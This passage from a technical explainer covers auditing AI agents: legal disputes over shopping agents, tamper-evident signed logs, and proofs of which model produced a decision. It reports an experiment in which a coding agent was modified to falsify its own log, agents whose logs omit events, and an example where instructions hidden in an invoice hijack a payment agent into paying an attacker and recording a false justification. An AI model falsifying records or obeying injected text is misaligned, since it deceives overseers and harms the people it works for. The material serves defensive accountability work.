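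On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool and that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, so they didn't have to decide whether the customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal. A claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

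The ruling depends heavily on Comet's design. The law firm Cooley's analysis, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), stresses that Perplexity's servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's. A company whose own servers contact the shop, or that has more control over its agent, could still be liable. The ruling was also only a preliminary judgement of Amazon's chances and left open claims based on contract.

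Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the alleged contradiction concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, it could undermine the fact on which the August ruling rests.

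Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse uses passwords and payment details from secure storage but can't see them. Both claims could be true, because Meta could still have access to a password that the language model can't see. The block shows that a site can sometimes recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself, although Constantin's report doesn't explain how Amazon does this or how many visits it misses.

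### Objections to compulsory identification

Services can easily exclude an agent that identifies itself. Amazon argues that they should be free to decide whether to take part, as restaurants do with delivery apps. But a large shop could use that freedom to keep out agents that compare prices or skip its advertising. One of Amazon's complaints about Muse is that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which has little to do with impersonation. The Ninth Circuit sided with customers on this point, writing that the order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports. It also found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing.

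The law can require agents to identify themselves without giving websites the right to refuse them. European payment law requires licensed payment apps to identify themselves to a bank with a certificate, and requires the bank to let them in if the customer agrees. A similar rule for shopping agents would let Northfield see which company runs Ana's agent, but wouldn't let it turn the agent away for finding a cheaper supplier. However, the rule would need a licensing body, and small developers might struggle to get a licence.

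Permanent identifiers raise a privacy objection because an agent presents the same one to every service it uses. A pharmacy, a bank and a job site could compare their logs and work out that one person visited all three. If the identifier is on a public blockchain, anyone can also look up when its owner registered it and changed its keys. Xu and colleagues leave privacy to future work and acknowledge that repeated checks can reveal how an agent operates.

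The usual reply is selective disclosure, in which the agent reveals only what the service needs. Northfield's shop doesn't need Ana's name or job title to sell her paper. It needs to know that the agent may order for her company, and up to what amount. In one common method, the issuer gives each attribute its own random number, called a salt, and computes

*h*ᵢ = H(saltᵢ, attributeᵢ, valueᵢ)

The issuer signs the list of hashes and gives the agent all the salts and values. To prove a spending limit of 60 euros, the agent sends the signed list with the salt and value for that one attribute. The shop computes the hash and finds it in the list. The salts keep the shop from guessing the other attributes. Without them, it could hash every name in the company's staff directory and see which one matched.

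Selective disclosure lets an agent hide attributes, but it may not stop services from tracking the agent. Ramil and colleagues let an agent choose which attributes to show each service, but under their definition every disclosure includes the agent's DID, so two services can still match their records. Reusing the same signed list of hashes creates the same problem. The agent can avoid both problems by using a different identifier for each service and a fresh credential for each visit. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Ramil and colleagues offer as an optional addition, let an agent prove that it meets a condition without revealing the underlying data.

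The more thoroughly an agent hides its identity, the harder it is to ban after it misbehaves. If every visit looks new, Northfield can't tell one agent placing a hundred false orders from a hundred honest customers. The issuer could keep a sealed record of which credentials it gave to whom and stop issuing them to an agent after a complaint. Northfield would then have to trust the issuer to act on its complaints, and Ana would have to trust the issuer not to open the record for anyone who asks.

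## Keeping a signed log of agents' decisions

When Ana's orchestrator pays invoice 4711 in the morning, it can prove its identity, check the payments API's identity and show that Ana approved the order. By the afternoon it has deleted its keys. If Northfield Paper complains in March that the money never arrived, an investigator will have only the records that somebody kept. A signed decision log should let the investigator establish who ordered the payment, on whose authority and on what information, even if someone at the company wants a different conclusion.

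### What an entry has to contain

The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires tamper-evident audit records, meaning that a later change leaves detectable traces. It also sets a minimum list of contents, which leaves out several things an investigator would need:

| Content | What the investigator learns from it | In the AIMS minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identifier | Which run acted | Yes |
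| User's identifier | For whom it acted | Yes, if there is a user |
| Hash of the delegation token | Which grant it used | No |
| Hashes of the inputs | What it had read | No |
| Service and action | What it asked for, and where | Yes |
| Arguments of the action | Payee, account and amount | No |
| Policy result | Whether the request was allowed | Yes |
| Time and job number | When it acted, and which other entries belong to the job | Yes |
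| Risk state | Whether, for example, the environment check had passed | Yes |
| Revocations and their causes | Why access changed later | Yes |
| Hash of the previous entry | Whether an entry is missing before this one | No |

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the AIMS list includes the requested action but not the values that determine its effect, such as a recipient. This omission matters most for payments. An entry could meet the minimum without showing whether the orchestrator sent 400 euros to Northfield or 40,000 euros to a stranger.

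A fuller entry for invoice 4711 could look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight digits:

```
{"number":48213,
"time":"2026-12-04T10:00:00Z",
"job":"invoice-4711",
"agent":"spiffe://company.example/orchestrator/b81f",
"user":"ana",
"token_hash":"5d0e71c9",
"input_hashes":{"request":"a3f81b20",
  "invoice":"c94e02d7",
  "supplier_record":"17b6fe58"},
"service":"https://payments.example",
"action":"create payment",
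"arguments":{"payee":"Northfield Paper",
  "account":"DE02100100109307118603",
  "amount":"400.00","currency":"EUR"},
"policy":{"version":"12","result":"allow"},
"risk":"environment check passed",
"previous":"e2c7904b"}
```

The entry contains a hash of the token rather than the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could try to use the token. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend hashing it, though they don't include this in their minimum list. The input hashes are useful only if the company keeps the originals. The investigator can then hash the stored supplier record and compare the result with `17b6fe58`. If they match, the orchestrator used the account that was on file, and she should look at who last changed the supplier register.

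The entry records an order, not a completed payment, so the API's response belongs in a second entry with the same job number. Refused orders need entries too, since an attacker's failed attempts often come before the successful one. The program that writes the log must always use the same field sequence and spacing, because even an extra space changes the hash.

### From a signature to a published root

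The simplest protection is to sign each entry. Someone without the signing key then can't change a recorded amount without invalidating that entry's signature. But they can delete the whole entry, and the remaining signatures will still verify.

Chaining the entries exposes the gap. Each entry gets a hash that also depends on the one before it,

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data, and the logging program signs *h*ᵢ. If someone removes entry 48,213, the hash of entry 48,214 no longer comes out right. Swapping two entries or slipping in a new one has the same effect. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published this idea in 1991, in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. They wanted a time-stamping service that couldn't backdate documents for a favoured customer. Because each stamp was linked to the one before it, a backdated document would have had to fit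 between two stamps that other customers already held.

A hash chain has two weaknesses. Someone can delete the latest entries undetected, because no remaining entry depends on them. Someone who controls both the log and the signing key can also change an old entry, then recompute and sign everything after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system that runs on a different machine from the agent and uses a hash chain for its log. The system's check distinguishes a missing entry number, a wrong previous hash and altered contents, but it can detect a complete rewrite only by comparing the chain with a copy of its latest hash kept elsewhere.

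Checking one entry against the latest hash is also slow, because the investigator needs every entry that came after it, including entries about other people's business. A Merkle tree avoids this. The logging program hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. With four entries:

*L*₁ = H(0 ‖ entry₁), and likewise *L*₂, *L*₃ and *L*₄

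*N*₁₂ = H(1 ‖ *L*₁ ‖ *L*₂) and *N*₃₄ = H(1 ‖ *L*₃ ‖ *L*₄)

root = H(1 ‖ *N*₁₂ ‖ *N*₃₄)

The 0 and 1 at the front keep anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company provides the entry, *L*₄ and *N*₁₂. The investigator computes *L*₃, then *N*₃₄, then the root, and compares it with the root she already has.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A log with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries has 20 levels, so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A company that processes 300 invoices a day and writes ten entries for each would need almost a year to fill this log. Doubling the log's size would add one hash to the proof.

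In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach designed tree-based logs for a server that nobody has to trust. The server can prove that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a similar log for agents on their owner's computer, reports that Crosby and Wallach showed that 3 kilobytes of proof are enough for a log of 80 million events.

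The investigator still needs a trustworthy copy of the root. If the company supplies both the root and the entry, it can change the entry and build a new tree to match. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that anyone reading a log kept within the operator's own systems still has to trust the operator. The company should therefore send each root outside the company as soon as it is created, for example to its auditor, a time-stamping service or a public blockchain. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against signed mandates, aims to use officially recognised timestamps, which are presumed intact under European law. Whoever controls the log can still rewrite entries that aren't yet covered by a published root, so hourly publication leaves an attacker up to an hour to change an entry.

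| Tampering | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Somebody without the signing key changes an amount | The signature |
| Somebody deletes, adds or swaps entries in the middle | The chain |
| Somebody cuts off the last 50 entries | A root published after they were written |
| The company rewrites the log and signs it again | A root published before the rewrite |
| The company shows its bank one log and its auditor another | The bank and the auditor comparing roots |
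| The agent pays a stranger and writes no entry | None of these |

With the tree, checking the log takes so little work that people outside the company can do it, although the tree detects no tampering that a chain would miss.

### The agent, the gateway or the recipient

The program around the language model usually writes the log. To test how far such a log can be trusted, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, modified the coding agent aider to falsify its own log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The log's hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because aider falsified the entries before hashing them.

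Logs can also be incomplete without any attack. SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejects a reply in which the model calls several tools at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model had this or a similar gap, and each log looked complete. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

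Reading a log carefully is not a reliable way to detect tampering. Dai and colleagues changed one thing in each of 115 logs, then asked AI models and people whether these logs and the originals had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. By majority vote, human readers recognised 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

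A second, independently written record worked far better. The researchers recorded what passed between each agent's program and its model, then compared this record with the agent's log to find events the agent had left out or made up. On runs with a model they hadn't used before, under rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

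For Ana's payment, the second writer could be a gateway between the orchestrator and the payments API, or the API itself.

| Who signs | What the signer observes | What the signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The inputs, the model's output and the order | Whether a hijacked or faulty agent left something out or made it up |
| A gateway | Every request that passes through it | Requests that took another route, and collusion if the same people run both |
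| The recipient | The order as it arrived, and what the recipient did with it | Why the agent sent it, and what the agent did elsewhere |

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, compares seven existing systems for signed agent records and finds that nearly all sign on the side of whoever operates the agent. In Signet, the exception, the tool server signs its responses with its own key, although Figuera's comparison table gives Signet no credit for this. His own protocol, Sello, has the recipient sign:

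1. The login server puts a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, here the company, into the access token.
2. The payments API checks the token and carries out or refuses the order. It then writes a receipt with the agent's identifier, the type of action, hashes of the request and the response, the result and the time.
3. The API encrypts the receipt so that only the company can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log.
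4. The company hashes its copy of the token, looks up the entries filed under that hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

A hijacked orchestrator can't have the receipts encrypted for somebody else, because changing the key in the token would invalidate the login server's signature. But the company has to keep the hash of every token it uses, which means keeping many hashes if an agent gets a new token every five minutes.

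Receipts need very little storage or computing time. Each takes up 467 bytes, and on a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28. At 3,000 receipts a day, an API would use 1.4 megabytes of storage and less than 1.5 seconds of computing time. These figures exclude sending receipts to the public log, which Figuera didn't measure. He suggests that services send receipts in the background, but an API that crashes just after making a payment may then never send the receipt.

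The bigger problem is that services have no reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. For payments, the company's bank statement is already a rough substitute. It lists every payment that left the account, including any that the orchestrator didn't log, but it doesn't name the agent.

### Entries that nobody wrote

Zhao proves that better cryptography can't reveal a missing entry. Suppose the company claims that Ana's grants covered every payment the orchestrator ordered in December. In one possible history, the orchestrator ordered two payments, both covered, and logged them. In another, it also sent money to a stranger and didn't log it. The log is identical in both histories, including the signatures, the chain and the published root. Anyone who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both, so they can't confirm the claim without being wrong in the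 second.

The claim is much easier to disprove than to confirm. A single payment in the API's records with no matching grant at the login server disproves it, if the server's list of grants is complete. Confirming it requires an independent record that would have shown any violation, such as the log of a gateway that every payment must pass through. *Mandato* says that an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting the operator. Zhao's argument implies that this is possible only for actions that had to pass through *Mandato*'s own checks.

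A hypothetical example from Zhao also shows why the second record has to identify the agent. A mail gateway lists four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three, and its signatures are valid. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, or the log entry may have been lost. A person may also have used the account, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the email unless each run has its own identity.

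Numbering the jobs in advance reveals some omissions. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a system for checking evaluations of agents, issued 30 signed tickets before a test began, and each ticket needed a receipt for an accepted or rejected result. When the researchers removed the last receipt, the other 29 still formed a valid chain, but the ticket without a receipt revealed the gap. Ana's company could issue a ticket for each of the day's 300 invoices. This would reveal a missing invoice, but not a 301st payment made by the orchestrator.

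The payments API could go further and refuse any order that doesn't come with proof of a log entry. Payments would then have to wait for the log and would stop when it failed. The proof also has to be compulsory, because an attacker would otherwise leave it out. In tests described in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026), a checking program rejected all 700 signed messages in which the researchers had altered a receipt's details, but accepted 100 messages with a missing receipt because the tests had made receipts optional for those messages.

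Comparing the orchestrator's log with the bank statement every week is probably the most useful check for a small company. Someone can test it by making a one-euro payment through the API without the orchestrator and seeing whether anybody asks about it.

### A stolen signing key

Anyone who steals the log's signing key can write false entries that pass verification. If the key never changes, they can also forge entries dated last year.

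Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a remedy in 1998, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging machine uses a new key for each entry, computes it from the old one, and then deletes the old one:

*k*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*k*ᵢ)

An attacker who breaks in gets the key for the next entry but can't reverse the hash function to recover the earlier keys. The attacker can forge later entries and delete earlier ones, but can't rewrite earlier ones unnoticed. A separate, trusted machine keeps the first key and uses it to check the log. That machine could also forge the whole log, because the scheme uses message authentication codes instead of signatures. Later schemes use public-key signatures, so whoever checks the log can't forge it.

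Session-bound identities provide part of this protection. The orchestrator deletes its private key after paying invoice 4711, so someone who breaks in next week can't sign anything as `b81f`. But the company has to keep the matching certificate, and the investigator's software has to accept a signature whose certificate has since expired, if she can show that the signature predates the expiry.

The time written in a receipt can't show whether it was signed before the key was stolen, because a thief can write any time he likes. Sello instead uses the time the public log received the receipt, and rejects any that arrived after the service's key was revoked. Forgeries that arrive between the theft and the revocation are still accepted. Moving the revocation date back to the day of the theft would exclude them, but it would also exclude every honest receipt from the same period.

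Key theft also weakens non-repudiation, the property that a signer can't credibly deny having signed something. A signature proves only that somebody used the key, so Ana could say that malware approved the payment on her phone, and a dishonest user could leak his own key and then blame a thief. The signature is stronger evidence that the owner signed if the key was in hardware that doesn't release it, if an outside log recorded the signature at once, and if nobody reported a theft before the bill arrived. Even then, as Zhao notes, neither a grant nor a confirmation shows what the person who approved it understood.

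### Two versions of the same log

A company that controls its log can keep two versions of it. For example, it can show the bank a log that includes a payment to a stranger and show the auditor one that omits it. Both logs have valid signatures, an unbroken hash chain and a correct Merkle tree. This is called equivocation, and it works as long as the bank and the auditor don't compare the root hashes of their trees.

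Witnesses can make the comparison for them. A witness keeps the last root it signed and signs a new one only with proof that the new tree extends the old. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If there are *n* witnesses and readers require *t* signatures, two conflicting roots need 2*t* signatures between them, so at least 2*t* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the company would have to corrupt three witnesses to get both roots accepted. If the same cloud provider runs all five, corrupting that provider may be enough.

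Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers specified in 2013, brought public tree-based logs into everyday use. Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue, and anyone can search the logs for certificates that a website's owner never requested. The logs don't prevent forged certificates, but they make it hard for an attacker to use one on the web without leaving public evidence.

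The IETF has since generalised this design under the name SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). The standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), was published in June and defines a transparency service that accepts signed statements of any kind. The service verifies the signature, applies its published rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains a proof like the one for entry 3 above, so a reader can check the receipt without contacting the service.

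SCITT was designed for statements about software, such as lists of components. An individual draft submitted to the IETF adapts it to agents, with chained receipts that record what an agent did, for whom, under which policy and with what result. Such a draft doesn't need a working group's agreement, and Figuera found in May that none of the SCITT group's own documents covered agents' tool calls. The group's remaining work is further along. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists the programming interface for transparency services as with the standards editor, and gives 17 December as the date for a decision on a further receipt format.

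Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a registered statement may be false, and that its issuer may have registered only the statements that suit it. The order of entries in the log may also differ from the order in which agents signed them, so each agent still needs to chain its own entries. If someone steals the service's key, the standard lets the service roll its log back to a point before the theft. This seems a necessary exception to the rule that nobody may delete entries, but readers will have to trust the service about when the theft happened.

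A log operator can also cheat by withholding receipts. If the company asks for all receipts for a token and the operator returns only ten out of twenty, those ten still pass every check. Figuera lists three remedies, none of which Sello's first version requires: the operator signs a statement that the answer is complete, the company downloads the whole log and searches it itself, or services send each receipt to several independent logs.

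*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines most of these parts in a recorder for agents that work on long tasks. The recorder uses chained entries, Merkle trees with their roots on a blockchain, and encrypted contents that the company can reveal one event at a time. The design goal is to add less than a millisecond per event. The design explicitly excludes any guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

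### Signed reasons can be false

Many agents write down why they acted, and a company may want the log to include these reasons. Suppose instructions in the small print on invoice 4711 hijack the orchestrator, which pays the attacker and writes, "Bank account confirmed with supplier." The signature proves that the orchestrator's key signed this sentence and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that anyone contacted Northfield.

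An honest agent can also be wrong about its reasons. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not describe the computation that led to the payment. Proving which model ran wouldn't make the explanation true either.

When Dai and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 what had happened in the 14 runs whose logs contained an invented sentence, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time. When asked directly whether the logs were faithful, it flagged all 14. Across a larger set of runs, three models overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their evidence that rested on more than the agent's own words.

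The log should label the model's reasons and keep them in a separate field from facts that the surrounding program recorded. "Account matches supplier record `17b6fe58`" is a much better entry than a paragraph of reasoning, because an investigator can check it. The reasoning can still help the investigator find out how the agent was misled, since it may repeat a phrase from the small print the agent had read.

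### What European law requires, and what it lets people erase

According to Zhao, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic event logging. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 12 doesn't specify who must write the records or which ones would settle a dispute. A log that the agent writes about itself could meet the logging requirement and still omit the payment to the stranger.

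These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. A system already on the market or in use by then falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. An agent that pays supplier invoices is probably not high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants probably is.

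These logs contain personal data, and EU data protection law lets people ask a company to erase data about them that it no longer needs. The right has exceptions, such as for records that another law requires the company to keep. If no exception applies, the company may be legally required to delete an entry even though doing so would break the chain.

The usual solution is to keep the personal data outside the chain. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents of each entry, stores them separately and puts only their hashes and the decision in the chain. When the retention period ends, it clears the encrypted contents and adds an entry to record this. The investigator can still verify the chain and see that the system allowed a request at 10:00.

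A plain hash may not hide the data, however. Someone who knows which bank holds a German account has only ten billion account numbers to try, and a modern graphics card can hash that many in seconds. Adding a random salt before hashing prevents this, as in selective disclosure, provided the company deletes the salt together with the data. Names need similar protection, so each entry can contain a random code instead of "ana", and the company can later delete the table that links the code to her.

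Public logs make erasure harder because nobody can delete from them. Sello's receipts are encrypted, so the company can make its own receipts unreadable by destroying its private key, but it can't do this for just one receipt. If a copy of the key later leaks, all the receipts become readable again. Even without the key, anyone can see which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token, and could work out how often the company's agents make payments. A company that has to erase individual records is safer keeping the receipts private and publishing only the root.

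## Proving which model and code produced a decision

The signature on the log entry for invoice 4711 doesn't show that the expected language model chose the payee. Somebody may have swapped in a cheaper model, edited the prompt, or typed the order by hand and let the program sign it. The environment check at issuance may not rule this out either. As Ramil and colleagues point out, SPIFFE attests which machine or container is running, but not which model weights (the numbers learned in training) it uses.

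In 2024, a system called zkLLM produced a cryptographic proof of the output of a model with 13 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) gives zkLLM's proving time as 803 seconds for one pass through the model, which yields one token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. OWASP wrote in December 2025 that "cryptographic attestation mechanisms for LLMs do not yet exist", and recommended controlled hosting, adversarial testing and monitoring instead. Its statement was true of anything a company could have used for payments, though not of research.

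### Hardware that signs what it has loaded

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read or change through software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a current version, in which an Intel processor protects a whole virtual machine and an Nvidia graphics chip (GPU) extends the protection to the model's calculations. The company could use it like this:

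1. It records the expected hashes of the orchestrator's program, prompt and weights.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads.
3. That software hashes the prompt and the weights before using them, and adds the results to the measurement.
4. It generates a key pair in protected memory. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the public key, and the GPU signs a report about itself.
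5. A checker verifies both signatures with the manufacturers' certificates and compares the hashes with the expected ones.
6. The software signs each of the model's replies with its new key, together with a hash of the input.

Step 3 makes the report cover the model as well as the program. The key in steps 4 and 6 stops an operator from presenting a genuine report from one machine with an answer from another.

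This slows the model very little. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured a slowdown of about 1.5% for MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on four Nvidia B200 GPUs, and about 3% on eight. Badly configured software increased the slowdown to 30 or 40%. They measured only performance and assumed that the protection itself worked.

In 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues broke that protection with a device that sits between a memory module and its socket, built from second-hand parts costing less than $1,000 (*TEE.fail*, 2026). On current server processors, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. By watching the encrypted traffic while a processor signed a single report, the researchers could match ciphertexts to known values and recover an Intel attestation key. With that key they could sign a report about any software on any machine.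 They also passed Nvidia's check with a report from a different computer while running the workload unprotected.

Intel (2025) replied that its technology still isn't meant to stop such physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on an older AMD chip, the EPYC Milan, that extracts the secret seed behind its report-signing keys without physical access to the machine.

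Physical attacks are a serious concern here because the operator may have a reason to swap the model and can open the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that a trusted organisation, such as a large cloud provider, sign a certificate for the unique number of every processor in its guarded data centres. The checker compares this number with the one in the attestation evidence, which adds about five milliseconds. A dishonest reseller running a machine outside those data centres fails the check, even with a stolen attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to his own processor. But the checker must trust the cloud provider's guards and staff as well as the chip makers.

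### Running the model again

A checker who has the weights can rerun the computation if the company logs the prompt, the model version, the settings and the seed, which is the number that determines the model's random choices. *EigenAI* (2026) treats the output as fully determined by these and the type of hardware, so any honest rerun on the same type of hardware gives exactly the same bits.

On an ordinary server, the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round decimals, so the order of an addition can change its result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order a GPU uses can depend on how many other requests it is handling. A tiny difference can make the model choose a different word, which may change every later word. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four out of 20 repeated runs with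 the same model and input differed from the original.

One solution is a server that always calculates in the same order. *Vosti* (2026) defines a system as deterministic if a fixed model, configuration, prompt and sampler state always produce bit-identical scores for the next token. Its server does this about as fast as production software when most of the work is generating output.

The other solution is to accept small differences. Solberg (2026) describes one such method, TOPLOC, in *Sable*. The provider hashes features of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The checker then runs the same model on the same text and tests whether its own activations are close enough to the provider's. Since the reply is already known, the model can process all of it at once instead of word by word. However, because the test allows small differences, a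 provider that cheats by running a slightly compressed copy of the model may still pass.

Rerunning every decision doubles the computing work, so a checker would normally rerun a random sample. If a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for a tenth of its replies, the chance that *n* random reruns all miss the substitution is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1% at *n* = 44. But if somebody forged only the decision on invoice 4711, a random sample of 44 of the day's 300 invoices would have only a 15% chance of including it.

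A checker can also sample within one computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the activations in a Merkle tree, and the checker asks to see those along a path through the network, with the weights that connect them. On Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds, while producing a zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. But the checker does not detect a false value off the chosen path.

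*Maverick* (2026) needs no extra work from the server. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying a weight matrix *W* by a vector *x*. In the classic check for this, the client picks a secret random vector *r* and computes *r*ᵀ*W* once, in advance. When the server returns *y* as the product, the client tests whether

*r*ᵀ*y* = (*r*ᵀ*W*)*x*

which takes two short multiplications instead of one enormous one. A server that doesn't know *r* is very unlikely to find a wrong *y* that passes. With *Maverick*, a client needs 3.3 GB of storage to check Llama 4, whose weights fill about 400 GB. This suits a company that wants to check replies as they arrive. It is less useful for convincing an auditor later, because anyone who knows *r* can construct false answers that pass.

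### Proofs that hide the weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can show that its model produced a reply while keeping the weights secret. This takes roughly five steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without disclosing them.
2. It rewrites the model in whole-number arithmetic, because the proof needs exact values.
3. It runs the model and commits to the intermediate values.
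4. It turns the claim that every step follows from the one before into equations between polynomials. A hash of the commitments picks random points at which to compare the two sides.
5. The checker tests the equations at those points.

Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable agree at no more than *d* points. If the random point comes from a set of *q* values, a false equation passes with probability at most *d*/*q*. Solberg's system, Sable, draws its points from about 2¹²⁴ values.

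Proof systems calculate modulo a prime number, which could let a dishonest provider pass off a false result as correct. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 equals 2, so the provider could report 2 when the true sum is 9. Sable saves time by using a small prime, just under 2³¹, so Solberg adds limits to every step to keep both sides of each equation below the prime.

Proving has become much faster since zkLLM, but the newest systems prove quite different things:

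| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 58.8 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | 18.8 MB | By default, one token |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama-2-70B | 13.9 hours, mostly spent computing the integer version | 4.34 MiB | Five randomly chosen chunks out of 163 |

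If just one of the 163 chunks in *Seal, Then Sample* were false, a sample of five would catch it 3% of the time.

Anthropic released FlashProve in November. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way for users to detect a routing service that substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the reply. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. Batching speeds up proving, and Solberg reports 111 tokens per second for batches of 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens each, or about nine seconds per proof. At that rate, a 60-token payment order would still take nine minutes if every token had its own proof. FlashProve can check a whole reply at once, but against a looser standard, and it doesn't check random choices.

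Producing a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The proofs aren't strictly zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) also reports proofs of full replies, but for Qwen3-0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller than the model used with Sable.

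With any of these systems, the checker has to trust the mathematics and the software, but not the machine or its owner. The proof of FlashProve's protocol is machine-checked, but its programs have only had ordinary testing. The checker also needs to know that the commitment belongs to the right model. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the public weights, but for a secret model the checker has to take the provider's word.

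The proof also applies only to the whole-number version of the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If a company serves the original, a proof for the whole-number version doesn't verify the served model's output.

### Identifying a model from its answers

Most companies reach a model through an API that returns only text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists ways a provider could cheat them, such as serving a compressed copy of the model, substituting another model at random, or serving the advertised model only for known test questions.

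In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such substitution among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of well-known models. They found 17 of these services used across 187 research papers, and tested eight models from each of three services. They used LLMmap, a program that sends a model selected questions and compares its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the answers matched a different model from the one being sold. The GPT-5 sold by two of the resellers looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

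The researchers also ran LLMmap on six services of their own, three that served the promised model and three that substituted another. It wrongly flagged the honest services in 3% of tests and missed substitutions in 5%. Error rates like these would produce about one mismatch in 24 by chance, but the researchers found 11. Some of the 11 may still be errors or careless routing, because four matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, and a provider would be unlikely to save money that way.

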